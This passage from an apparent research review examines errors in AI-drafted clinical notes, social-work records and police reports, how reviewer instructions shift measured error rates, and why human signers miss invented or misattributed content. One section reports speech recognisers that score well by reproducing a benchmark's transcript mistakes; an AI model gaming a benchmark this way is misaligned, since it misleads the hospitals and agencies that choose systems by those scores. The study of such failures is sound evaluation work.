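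The clearest example is the invented examinations. Scribes B and C both included examination findings in notes of telephone consultations, where the clinician could not physically examine the patient. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet Scribe C's note has a physical examination section describing the rash. When a patient said that pain had "started yesterday", Scribe C gave a calendar date and added that the pain began in mid-morning.

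Other errors look more like mishearings. Scribe C recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet with a similar name. It also recorded that a patient had measured a temperature of 13.7°C at home. Scribe B changed a blood sugar result from about 7.7% to 7.0%, which could be a misheard digit. But Scribe A had six findings in the same group of distorted diabetes results, so a drafting model can also get a number wrong when it has the correct one in writing.

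Both kinds of scribe missed a correction in one consultation. The clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace instead. Scribe A's note says that the clinician applied the thumb splint, and Scribe B made a similar mistake. The transcript that Scribe A received contained the clinician's words, so better speech recognition would not have helped. All eleven findings of this kind came from that consultation, so they can't show how often scribes miss a correction.

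The search for words or facts credited to the wrong person or source produced 28 upheld findings, about 5% of the total. The largest group of these errors came from a single consultation, in which Scribe C recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. The count is low, but the British recordings pair one clinician with one actor, so a scribe has fewer voices to confuse than in a visit with a spouse and a nurse in the room. The recordings also come with transcripts clear enough to check against, unlike much body-camera audio.

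A cleaner test would run the same scribe on both the recording and the reference transcript, then compare the errors in the two notes. The difference would show how much error the listening steps add, at least for that scribe.

### How the instruction to the reviewer changes the rate

The 31.3% also depends on how strict the reviewer was. To measure this, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same transcripts and settings but a different instruction. The model now had to uphold any candidate, however small or debatable, that a sensible colleague would ask to have fixed before filing the note.

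| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Share upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A "lenient" instruction here is one that accepts a claimed error more readily, so it leads to a higher error count. The second instruction kept all 134 findings that the panel had upheld and added 889. Using GPT-5.5 as the only reviewer under the strict instruction would also have doubled the share of notes counted as faulty. A supplier and a critic could therefore publish very different error rates for the same notes while both describing their methods accurately.

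Fox and colleagues say that neither the strict figure nor the lenient one is the true rate. The strict figure is easier to interpret. It is the share of notes with an error that the panel found no defensible reason to dismiss, but it misses some serious mistakes. Text under the wrong heading is easy to excuse as a matter of style, and the panel upheld only 4.3% of these candidate errors in the sample under the strict instruction, against 88.5% under the lenient one. Jaiswal and colleagues described how putting a patient's complaint among the clinician's findings can change what a later doctor thinks somebody observed.

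A doctor on the research team, who didn't know the panel's decisions, accepted 20 of the 21 candidate errors that the panel had upheld, and an outside clinician accepted 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 candidates in their samples that the panel had rejected. Either the rejected candidates were real errors too, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown. The test was too small and one-sided to show which, but it gives some reason to think that 31.3% is too low.

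How strictly reviewers judge errors also affects which kinds seem common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits, but only 23.1% of the findings that this panel upheld. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by checking the transcript, but must judge whether a note should have mentioned something. The panel upheld 32.2% of candidate dose and measurement errors and 6.1% of candidate omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had dismissed ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

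Other researchers have also found that error rates depend on how errors are identified. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a vendor, cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Bergman and colleagues, also at a vendor, reported errors in 24.4% of AI notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them without help. In separate work, Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

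The unit of counting matters as well. In the largest study of individual sentences that Fox and colleagues cite, Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written. They judged that 1.47% contained invented material. If a note has *n* sentences and each has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the share of notes with at least one wrong sentence is

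$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1.5% of sentences contained an invented statement and these errors occurred independently, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Real errors cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share would be lower, but a large minority of notes could still contain an invented statement even when 98.5% of sentences are accurate.

### Doctors rating their own drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes from real clinic visits. They rated 356 of those drafts and found omissions in 18%, inventions in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026). The last category covers things people said during the visit that the software wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, so there is no separate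 figure for misattribution.

The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, had an error rated 4 or 5. These errors included an incorrect statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

The examples of misattribution received low ratings. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's, and the doctor rated it 2. A draft that attributed the clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient got a 1, and one that attributed the clinician's remark about a dose to a parent got a 0. In Taylor's totals, a rating of 0 counts as no concern, so the 9.3% excludes errors like the last one.

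Low ratings may be right for these cases, depending on what happens next. A doctor who knows the couple may see the spouse's anxiety medicine in the patient's note as a small slip, but an emergency doctor who reads the note a year later has no reason to doubt it.

At least one error rated 1 or higher appeared in 32% of the notes, almost the same as the 31.3% in the three-scribe study. The shares with omissions were also similar, at 18% and 15.4%. I don't find the match very reassuring. The software was two years older, the doctors had volunteered for the trial, and they judged the drafts a few hours after the visit without comparing them with a transcript. A doctor who had forgotten a remark would not have noticed that it was missing.

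The interviews in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* give a better idea of how misattribution happens in ordinary clinics, though they can't supply a rate. Thirty clinicians at another Californian hospital system, UCI Health, discussed drafts from a scribe called Abridge. Five described cases in which attribution mistakes or somebody else's conversation put false history in a note. In one, the draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another, a nurse came in to discuss a chemotherapy order for a different patient, and the order ended up in the draft for the patient in the room.

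Readers can't tell from the finished sentence what caused the error. If the spouse said "I had a transplant" and the labelling step attributed the line to the patient, the drafting model repeated what it received. If the label was right, the drafting model confused two people. In the nurse's case, every label could have been correct, because the error was treating everything said in the room as being about one patient.

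Clinicians also described drafts that overstated how certain a diagnosis was, an error that no transcript check would find. One said they had called a diagnosis possible, but the draft stated it as definite. Another found that the draft listed a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Drafts could also keep a patient's early account after the patient had clarified it, much as the two scribes kept the thumb splint.

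Nearly all of those interviewed were frequent users who had recorded more than 50 visits with the scribe. People who had tried it and given up would probably have described worse errors.

### Comparisons with notes written by people

Doctors also leave things out and write things that nobody said. Palm and colleagues (2025) compared a vendor's ambient AI notes with physicians' notes for the same visits. Raters answered one yes-or-no question about invented content and flagged 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

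Fox and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the question was too broad. They may be right, since a doctor may write down something they saw during an examination but didn't say aloud, or something they remember from an earlier visit. A rater working from the conversation would have no evidence for either. But some of the 20% may be mistakes, such as text left over from a template.

The eleven-point gap is more useful than the two figures behind it, since the same question applied to both kinds of note. The vendor was assessing its own product, and I would expect any bias to favor it, so the finding that its notes did worse is fairly believable. The comparison doesn't measure how harmful the inventions were.

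Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in quality when eleven AI scribe products and eighteen human note-takers wrote notes on five standard primary-care cases. Thirty blinded raters scored the AI notes lower than the human notes in every area of an adapted PDQI-9, a common scale for judging clinical notes.

Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on this scale had a correlation of only 0.07, so the score depended mostly on the rater. Averaging across thirty raters reduces that problem, and a difference in the same direction in every area is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scale measures qualities such as thoroughness and organisation, so a note that records the wrong allergy could still score well.

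People taking notes on a standard case for a study may also be more careful than a doctor at the end of a long clinic. Neither study shows what happens to an AI draft after a doctor corrects it, and the corrected note is what ends up in the record.

### Social work records

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published a study of AI transcription in social care. Its researcher Oliver Bruff presented the results in a webinar for the Scottish children's care organisation CELCIS, which published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and people who develop or evaluate them. The participants came from 17 local authorities, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article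 by one of the institute's associate directors.

The most serious error was a client's record that described symptoms of suicidal thinking. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, quotes the social worker as saying that the client had "at no point" talked about suicidal thoughts. The social worker removed the passage before the record went into the council's system. A false entry like this could change how later professionals treat the client, and could influence a decision about the care of the client's children.

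It isn't clear whether the recogniser misheard something or the drafting model drew a conclusion from a client who sounded low.

Other participants reported wrong or misspelled names and what Parker calls "gibberish" around names. Some drafts might have been correct in every fact but gave space to the weather or somebody's pets when the important matter was that a child's parents were having severe arguments. One social worker called the software's language about children horrific and spent a long time rewriting it.

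The same people were mostly enthusiastic. Some said they had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes. Several could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years, and many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said a pilot of the Magic Notes tool had saved staff up to nine hours a week. Morgan also believes the records have become more detailed and accurate, but gave no count of errors.

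The people who reported errors wanted to keep using the software, which makes their reports more credible but doesn't show that errors are frequent. CELCIS reports Bruff as saying that it is difficult to know how often such errors occur, because councils evaluate the tools separately and usually look at time saved. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's description of current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". One transcription tool was already in use in 85 local authorities in 2025.

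Parker suggests that careful use of these tools, even with their errors, could produce records as good as or better than a stretched social worker's own notes. That seems quite likely for ordinary details, because a social worker who writes up a visit two days later will have forgotten things that a recording keeps. But the social worker is much less likely than the software to write down suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned. The software may therefore reduce omissions but add invented statements, and an overall quality score would not show this difference.

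The institute's report similarly warns of "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records", in a passage that Rowley reproduces for probation staff in *Scribe and Prejudice*. Some interviewees had seen misrepresentations that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware of the risk.

### Police reports

The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report is still the claim that an officer had turned into a frog. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* first reported the error. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing two products, Code Four and Axon's Draft One, and the story does not specify which one wrote the draft. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), published on 7 January, dates the incident to the previous month, so it probably happened in December 2025, although a later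 account from Northeastern suggests January.

The recogniser may well have transcribed the film's words correctly. The first error was including a voice from a screen in the transcript as if it belonged to someone at the scene, and the second was reporting what the voice said as something that had happened. Word error rate would not have revealed either error if the reference transcript included the film.

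The police later staged a traffic stop to show a reporter how Code Four worked. The stop followed a planned script, and its audio was probably about as easy as police audio gets. Code Four's draft was fairly normal but still needed corrections. A Heber City sergeant told the station that the software was saving six to eight hours a week.

Officers elsewhere have been less satisfied. In July 2026, Forbes published emails from the police in Lafayette, who had spent seven months testing another Axon product, Form One. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes their findings that Form One had trouble recording the right names and number plates, even when these were stated clearly in the camera footage. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes because of the errors. If the names and plates were audible, noise is an unlikely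 cause, but the same recogniser problems with rare names and strings of digits could explain the errors.

These emails show that the errors annoyed officers, but not how many forms contained errors. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, has also cited customer reports that Axon's report-writing product does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and loud surroundings. This agrees with the transcription research, but customers who write in about a product are not a random sample.

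There appears to be no published count of errors in filed police reports. The closest figures, such as those from Piza and Reid's comparison of transcripts from 176 videos, cover earlier steps in producing a report. Axon's blind test of its reports did not score how well they matched the recordings.

A researcher with access to both the recordings and the filed reports could count the errors in the reports. The count could not separate the software's errors from the officer's, because Axon does not keep the original draft. If a report left out a suspect's denial, for example, the researcher could not tell whether the software missed it or the officer deleted it. The researcher would also need a matching set of reports that officers wrote unaided for comparison, since those contain errors too.

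In *AI is writing police reports*, the American criminologists Fradella and White (2026) describe the early evidence on AI tools that draft these reports as unpromising and the risks as significant. They warn that reports can contain errors even when officers review the drafts. They also note that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, which makes the police report the main account of many cases. If a defendant pleads guilty based on a report, the court may never hear the recording.

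## What a human reviewer catches and misses

The person who signs a draft is the last check before it enters the record. As Fox and colleagues point out, the usual reassurance about ambient scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Police drafting tools rely on the officer in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that about three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers. In many of these agencies, the officer who signs is probably the only check.

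How well human review works depends on the kind of error. A reviewer may notice that a sentence makes no sense, remember the conversation differently, or play the recording, but all three checks can miss some errors.

### Absurd errors and plausible ones

An AI-generated police report in Utah said that an officer had turned into a frog. Anyone could see that this was wrong without the recording, but most errors are much harder to see. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes the police there as saying that the incident taught them "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

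In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, warned police about a report in which Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. Criminal Legal News reports that the office stopped accepting narratives written with AI help, and that Daniel Clark, the chief deputy prosecutor, expected "devastating" consequences if an officer testified to such an error. Only someone who had been at the scene or checked the shift records could catch this error, because a sentence that lists an extra officer reads like any other.

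Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, counted errors of this quieter kind. They took interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, all speakers of Punjabi English, and cut each file to one voice and at most five minutes. The recogniser, CrisperWhisper, had an error rate of 10.3%. Around 60% of the errors were substitutions, with one word in place of another. For each substitution, the researchers judged whether the meaning had changed considerably and whether the wrong word still made sense in context. Both were true of 32.4%. As a share of all the words, that comes to

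$$0.103 \times 0.60 \times 0.324 \approx 0.020$$

or roughly 20 words in a 1,000-word interview. About 13 of those 20 (63.4%) also sound like the word they replaced, and the researchers expect these to be the hardest for a police transcriber to find. That part is still a theory, because they sorted the errors without giving the transcripts to checkers to see which ones they missed.

The number of hidden errors could well be higher than 20. The other 40% of errors were dropped or added words, which could include a lost "not", and the researchers did not sort these errors in this way. Each file also had only one voice, so the software could not attribute words to the wrong speaker. But many of the 20 will be in sentences that would not matter to a court.

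Dictated medical records also contain both obvious errors and plausible ones. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, read 200 records aloud to ten speech recognition systems and sorted the errors by hand. One transcript had "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", with "K9" for "canine" and "measly" for "mesially" (towards the midline). An orthodontist will notice that error. Another had "upper left canine" for "upper right canine", which is easier to miss because it is a valid description of a different tooth. In a record about extractions, that error could lead to the removal of a healthy tooth.

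Errors that altered the meaning without being obvious appeared in anything from 2% to 66% of transcripts. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe on clean recordings, with a language model correcting the text afterwards, and the worst from Dragon Medical One with background noise. The low figure has a drawback for the person signing. At 2%, a clinician would read about 49 transcripts without such an error for every one that had it, all in tidy grammar. O'Kane and colleagues worry that this polish leads people to trust the text too much. They had the original records to compare against, and they still report that spotting a tooth on the wrong side took vigilance. (Readers do like the polish. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that AI-drafted notes score well for organisation and that reviewers often prefer them.)

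Doctors checking medical texts for errors find them often but not reliably. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called MEDEC, in which two physicians judged whether each text contained an error. They were right 81% and 69% of the time, though some of their correct answers would come from guessing, since there were only two possible answers.

### Missing facts

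Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because nothing in the text marks them. If the draft about the domestic call leaves out the man's "I never touched her", the officer has to remember the line unprompted to notice that it's missing. The officer also can't treat every gap as a mistake, because a good report leaves out most of what people said.

Fox and colleagues collected published figures on how many omissions people find. Clinicians who read a summary with the source document beside them found 50.4%, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper limit. The figure comes from the work on *CARE* (2026), a system that marks possible omissions on screen. Its review study included only three clinicians, all of whom found more omissions with the marks displayed. Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words found 61.8% on average, with individuals ranging from 42% to 92%. Their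 task was easier because a missing word can leave a sentence that doesn't read properly.

Doctors often rely on memory when they sign ambient notes, with no source document open. The doctors in Taylor's pilot did the same when they rated their own drafts.

Repetition makes some omissions even harder to see. In the notes that Fox and colleagues built for their tests, just over half of the critical details that a scribe might plausibly get wrong appeared in more than one place. A scribe can therefore leave a finding out of the examination section but still refer to it in the conclusion, and someone who reads the conclusion has little reason to check the earlier section. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch such an omission.

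### What doctors corrected before signing

The best evidence for human review comes from dictated medical notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 American doctors dictated in 2016. Software wrote the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the errors remaining at each stage.

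| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

People removed nearly all of the errors, but transcriptionists removed most of them. They cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and doctors then cut the remainder by 49%. Ambient scribes and police drafting tools are normally used without a transcriptionist. If the doctors had received the software's text directly and removed the same 49%, about 240 significant errors would have remained in the notes instead of 21. That estimate is too high, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors and doctors would surely catch a larger share in the raw text. Still, it suggests that the figure of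 0.3 errors per 100 words is a poor guide to how well a doctor would do alone.

The doctors seem to have focused on the errors that mattered, since the total number of errors fell by only 29% at their step. But 16 signed notes still had marked blanks where a transcriptionist could not make out a word and had left it for the doctor to fill in. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. In another case, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

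Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Two of Zhou's annotators marked the same sample of 33 notes, and each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words, but a fifth concerned clinical information.

There is no equivalent count for police reports. EFF points out that without Axon's original drafts, nobody can tell whether officers correct the drafts or simply approve them. Criminal Legal News adds that some departments can't identify which reports began as AI drafts, because officers paste the text into their official reports.

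### The signer's memory

The strongest argument for relying on the signer is that they heard the conversation. The social worker who deleted the invented passage about suicidal thoughts knew it was wrong because they had been in the meeting. A manager reading the same fluent passage would have had no reason to doubt it.

Reviewers are also most likely to catch a speaker misattribution by remembering who said what. An officer who heard the man deny touching the woman may well notice that the draft attributes his denial to her. How often officers notice is unknown, because none of the detection rates above covers words credited to the wrong person.

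Memory fades, though, and doctors don't always sign notes the same day. In Zhou's sample, the median time between the corrected note coming back and the doctor signing it was 23 hours and 25 minutes. The average was more than four days, and one note went unsigned for 146 days.

A draft can also contain more than the signer remembers. Fortune (2024) described an Oklahoma City police sergeant named Gilbert, who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search. The software produced the report from body-camera audio in eight seconds, and Gilbert called it "100% accurate". It included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilbert did not remember hearing. The extra detail could be useful, but Gilbert could not have told from memory if the recogniser had turned "grey" into "green".

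The draft may then alter the memory that the signer is supposed to check it against. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and had them read again 24 hours later. They found that errors in an AI-generated report could distort people's memory and perceptions of the incident. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), their conference summary, adds that actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection.

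These participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who attended it should have a firmer memory to check the report against. But officers may attend several similar calls in one shift, which makes the details easier to mix up. If their memories do shift towards the draft, an officer could sincerely repeat the software's mistake from memory at trial and appear to confirm the report.

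A related risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest measurement in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

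These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, whereas a doctor signing a note may have only the note and their memory. That ought to make doctors more likely to accept a wrong statement in a note. But rating a mammogram takes judgement, and people may defer less to software on a question of fact, such as whether a patient mentioned an allergy an hour ago. The review also raises the concern that fluent text strengthens the bias, and reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

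### Playing the recording back

Anyone who doubts a draft can check it against the audio, if the audio still exists. This works well when the recording is clear. For example, a clinician who plays back "upper right canine" will hear "right". When the recording is unclear, reading the transcript first changes what people hear, an effect known as priming.

In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (2018), the Australian phonetician Helen Fraser played 76 people one minute of a very poor covert recording from a murder trial. She had invented the phrase "Adelaide bank account" because some of the recording's syllables vaguely suggested it. One listener wrote down the whole phrase without any hint, and another 19 wrote "bank account". Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find the phrase in the recording. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 said they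 thought they did.

The suggestion also affected how people heard the rest of the minute. In a different part of the recording, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" on their first attempt, compared with 37% of those who tried again after reading the invented phrase.

The other 39 listeners received a phrase from the police transcript, "At the start we made a pact", which had played a crucial role in the guilty verdict. Earlier research had shown that the phrase was wrong, and none of the 76 listeners had written anything like it unprompted. Eleven of the 39 now located it in the relevant part of the recording. Listeners are therefore much more likely to hear a suggested phrase when it roughly fits the sounds, as speech recognition errors often do.

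Priming can even make a listener hear words where there may be none. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) uses a 1994 emergency call in which David Bain, in New Zealand, reported finding his family murdered. A court convicted him of the killings. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that this was wrong. The court kept the passage from the jury, which found Bain not guilty.

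When 50 students listened to the passage without any suggestion, none heard the officer's phrase, and 19 heard no words at all. About half accepted the phrase once they had read it, most of them confidently. In the group that read it first, all but one of those who accepted it changed their minds when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe" instead. Fraser and Kinoshita conclude that a listener's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is a problem for a system in which an officer signs to confirm the words.

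An officer who checks a draft against body-camera audio is in much the same position as these listeners. Suppose the draft says that the man admitted touching the woman, but radio traffic partly masks the word "never" in the recording. Having read the admission, the officer may hear it in the audio too. The effect should be weaker for recordings made in a quiet consulting room, which are far clearer than Fraser's. Writing out what they hear may also help reviewers a little. All 37 listeners said they could hear "Adelaide bank account", but when 30 of them transcribed the recording again, only 24 wrote the full phrase.

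Playback also takes time, and people use these tools largely to save time. The police videos that Piza and Reid compared came to about 19 minutes per incident, so watching everything once would take about half the time Gilbert used to spend writing. Zhou and colleagues note that clinicians, too, are under pressure to spend less time on documentation and often review their notes only superficially.

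A person making a fresh transcript can still get it wrong. O'Kane and colleagues put the human error rate for general speech at around 5%, and people do much worse on bad recordings. Before Fraser gave any hints, 93% of the listeners wrote "money" in one 15-second stretch of the covert recording, but they agreed on little else. One wrote about a barbecue and a garden shed, and another about somebody trying to find a cheque.

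In *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, Harrington (2024) tested people and speech recognisers on different accents and levels of noise. In the human test, the power of the speech ranged from about four times that of the noise to half of it. Transcripts became significantly worse as the noise increased and substantially worse when the accent was unfamiliar. A reviewer who doesn't know the speaker's accent and is listening over traffic is therefore likely to struggle with the same passages as the software. Harrington also surveyed forensic transcription experts, found that their methods varied, and called for common standards and proficiency tests.

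## Testing a system on local recordings before it is used

A reviewer who can't make out a noisy passage can't correct the software's transcript of it. Before adopting a product, a police force or hospital therefore needs to know how often the software gets important words or speakers wrong on recordings like its own. Researchers have published methods for most parts of such a test, but a single procedure that combines them and sets pass marks has only been proposed.

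### What NHS England asks for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* leaves most of the testing to local organisations. They should define accuracy measures, ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, and confirm that the product works well for staff and patients with different accents. Once the product is in use, they should monitor it with data they collect and analyse independently of the manufacturer. Pilots can last up to four months, which is probably long enough for a proper test. The current version of the guidance dates from 29 July 2026, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

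The guidance sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of recordings. It asks organisations to review changes in a product's functions to see whether they alter its regulatory status, so a hospital could follow that advice and still not notice that an update had made the transcripts worse. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which had 30 suppliers in July 2026, leaves all assurance to the local organisation. Suppliers certify themselves, and officials check only that their evidence is complete.

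This guidance covers health and care settings in England, so it doesn't apply to police forces. They also can't simply adopt a procedure from forensic transcription, because the experts in Harrington's survey varied in their methods.

### Why benchmark scores don't transfer

A supplier may instead offer a word error rate on a public collection of recordings, which may be much easier to transcribe than the customer's. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two large recognisers had error rates of about 38% on English spoken by Nepali speakers, compared with about 2% to 3% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Accent can't account for the whole difference, because 24 of the 57 participants recorded in mild noise and the LibriSpeech scores came from the models' own documentation.

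Another problem is that a model can learn the benchmark itself. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 widely used open recognisers, mainly on VoxPopuli, a public collection of European Parliament speeches. VoxPopuli's official transcripts contain mistakes, such as "Mr President" where the speaker said "Thank you, Mr President". The researchers flagged such mistakes in roughly 3% of the words, so a recogniser that wrote exactly what people said would have an error rate of around 3%. The highest-scoring models often reproduced these mistakes, and could also produce a number that the researchers had silenced in the audio.

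This behaviour weakened on parliamentary speeches from June 2026, recorded after the models' training ended. The models mostly transcribed unfamiliar recordings faithfully, so the main harm is an inflated score. The researchers work for Hume AI, a voice software company with an interest in how customers compare products, but they have published their code, so others can repeat the tests.

Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the company added about 30 hours of private recordings to its popular ranking of speech recognisers, though the default average leaves them out. Scores on private recordings are harder to game, but a hospital still learns from them only how a product handles recordings made elsewhere.

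### A controlled test of eight systems

After their orthodontic dictation test, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a larger one that a hospital could use as a model. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, one researcher read aloud 100 published surgical case reports, averaging 329 words each, in a controlled setting, and the team ran the recordings through eight systems. Two other people checked 20 of the recordings against the written reports and found two wrong words in 5,932.

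The main measure was the share of transcripts with at least one clinically significant error. An error counted as clinically significant if it changed the meaning, wasn't obvious to a reader and could affect the patient's care. Two reviewers marked the errors and agreed on 96.6% of judgements, and a third settled the disagreements.

| System | Median word error rate | Transcripts with a significant error | Significant errors in 100 transcripts |
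|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1% | 30% | 42 |
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 54% | 89 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 53% | 89 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 48% | 87 |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 62% | 143 |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 44% | 77 |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 68% | 177 |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9% | 68% | 145 |

Heidi Health's word error rate was less than half of Whisper's, but more of its transcripts contained a significant error. A hospital choosing by word error rate could therefore be misled. The test doesn't show that Whisper is safer, though, because with 100 recordings the margins of error overlap for the two systems' shares of transcripts with a significant error. Test results and other investigations accounted for 30.4% of the significant errors. In one, a creatinine level, which measures kidney function, changed from 0.57 to 9.57.

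For four of the systems, each extra 100 words multiplied the odds of a significant error by between 2.7 and 3.3. A supplier could therefore report a higher share of clean transcripts by testing shorter documents. Counting errors per critical utterance largely avoids this problem.

These results come from one voice reading prepared text, without interruptions or background noise. O'Kane and colleagues expect more errors in a busy clinic. They also point out that the language model's training data may have included the published case reports, which would make its corrections look better. A test with only one speaker can't measure speaker misattribution, so a local test has to include other people.

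### Choosing the recordings

An agency could draw recordings at random from its own archive, within groups defined by noise, number of speakers, overlapping speech, language, accent and distress. Someone other than the supplier should make the draw. Even two levels of each feature would give 64 combinations, far too many to find enough recordings for each. It is more realistic to include enough recordings at every level of each feature, then add a few combinations that are common locally and likely to be dangerous, such as an outdoor domestic call with shouting.

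Recordings with steady noise and recordings with background voices belong in separate groups, because Jiang and colleagues found that the two cause different errors. If the archive has few noisy recordings, a tester can use their method to mix the agency's own street or ward noise into clear recordings and see which critical utterances change in the transcript. The mixed recordings don't reproduce the way people raise their voices over a siren, so they should supplement real noisy recordings.

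A test that deliberately includes many hard recordings will exaggerate the overall error rate. Suppose the software gets 8% of critical utterances wrong in hard recordings, which contain a tenth of all critical utterances, and 1% wrong in the rest. The true overall rate is 1.7%, but a sample with equal numbers of critical utterances from hard and easy recordings gives 4.5%. The agency can correct for this by weighting each group by its real share of critical utterances. It should still base its decision on the separate results, since *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, warns that changing which conditions enter the average can change the ranking of systems.

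*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes reporting, at minimum, the number of speakers, utterances and minutes of audio, along with the devices, recording conditions, and regional or demographic groups. It allows a small sample for a pilot but calls for larger samples and confidence intervals before anyone claims that a system is ready for use. Its reviewing panel includes fluent speakers of each language variety and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the subject.

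The agency should keep its test recordings private. *FFASR* never releases its test audio, and it excludes systems that run only on a supplier's servers because scoring them would mean sending the supplier the audio. A hospital that wants to test a cloud-based scribe can't exclude such systems. It could instead require the supplier to agree not to keep the recordings or train on them, and it could replace some of the recordings each year.

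### The reference transcripts and the scoring

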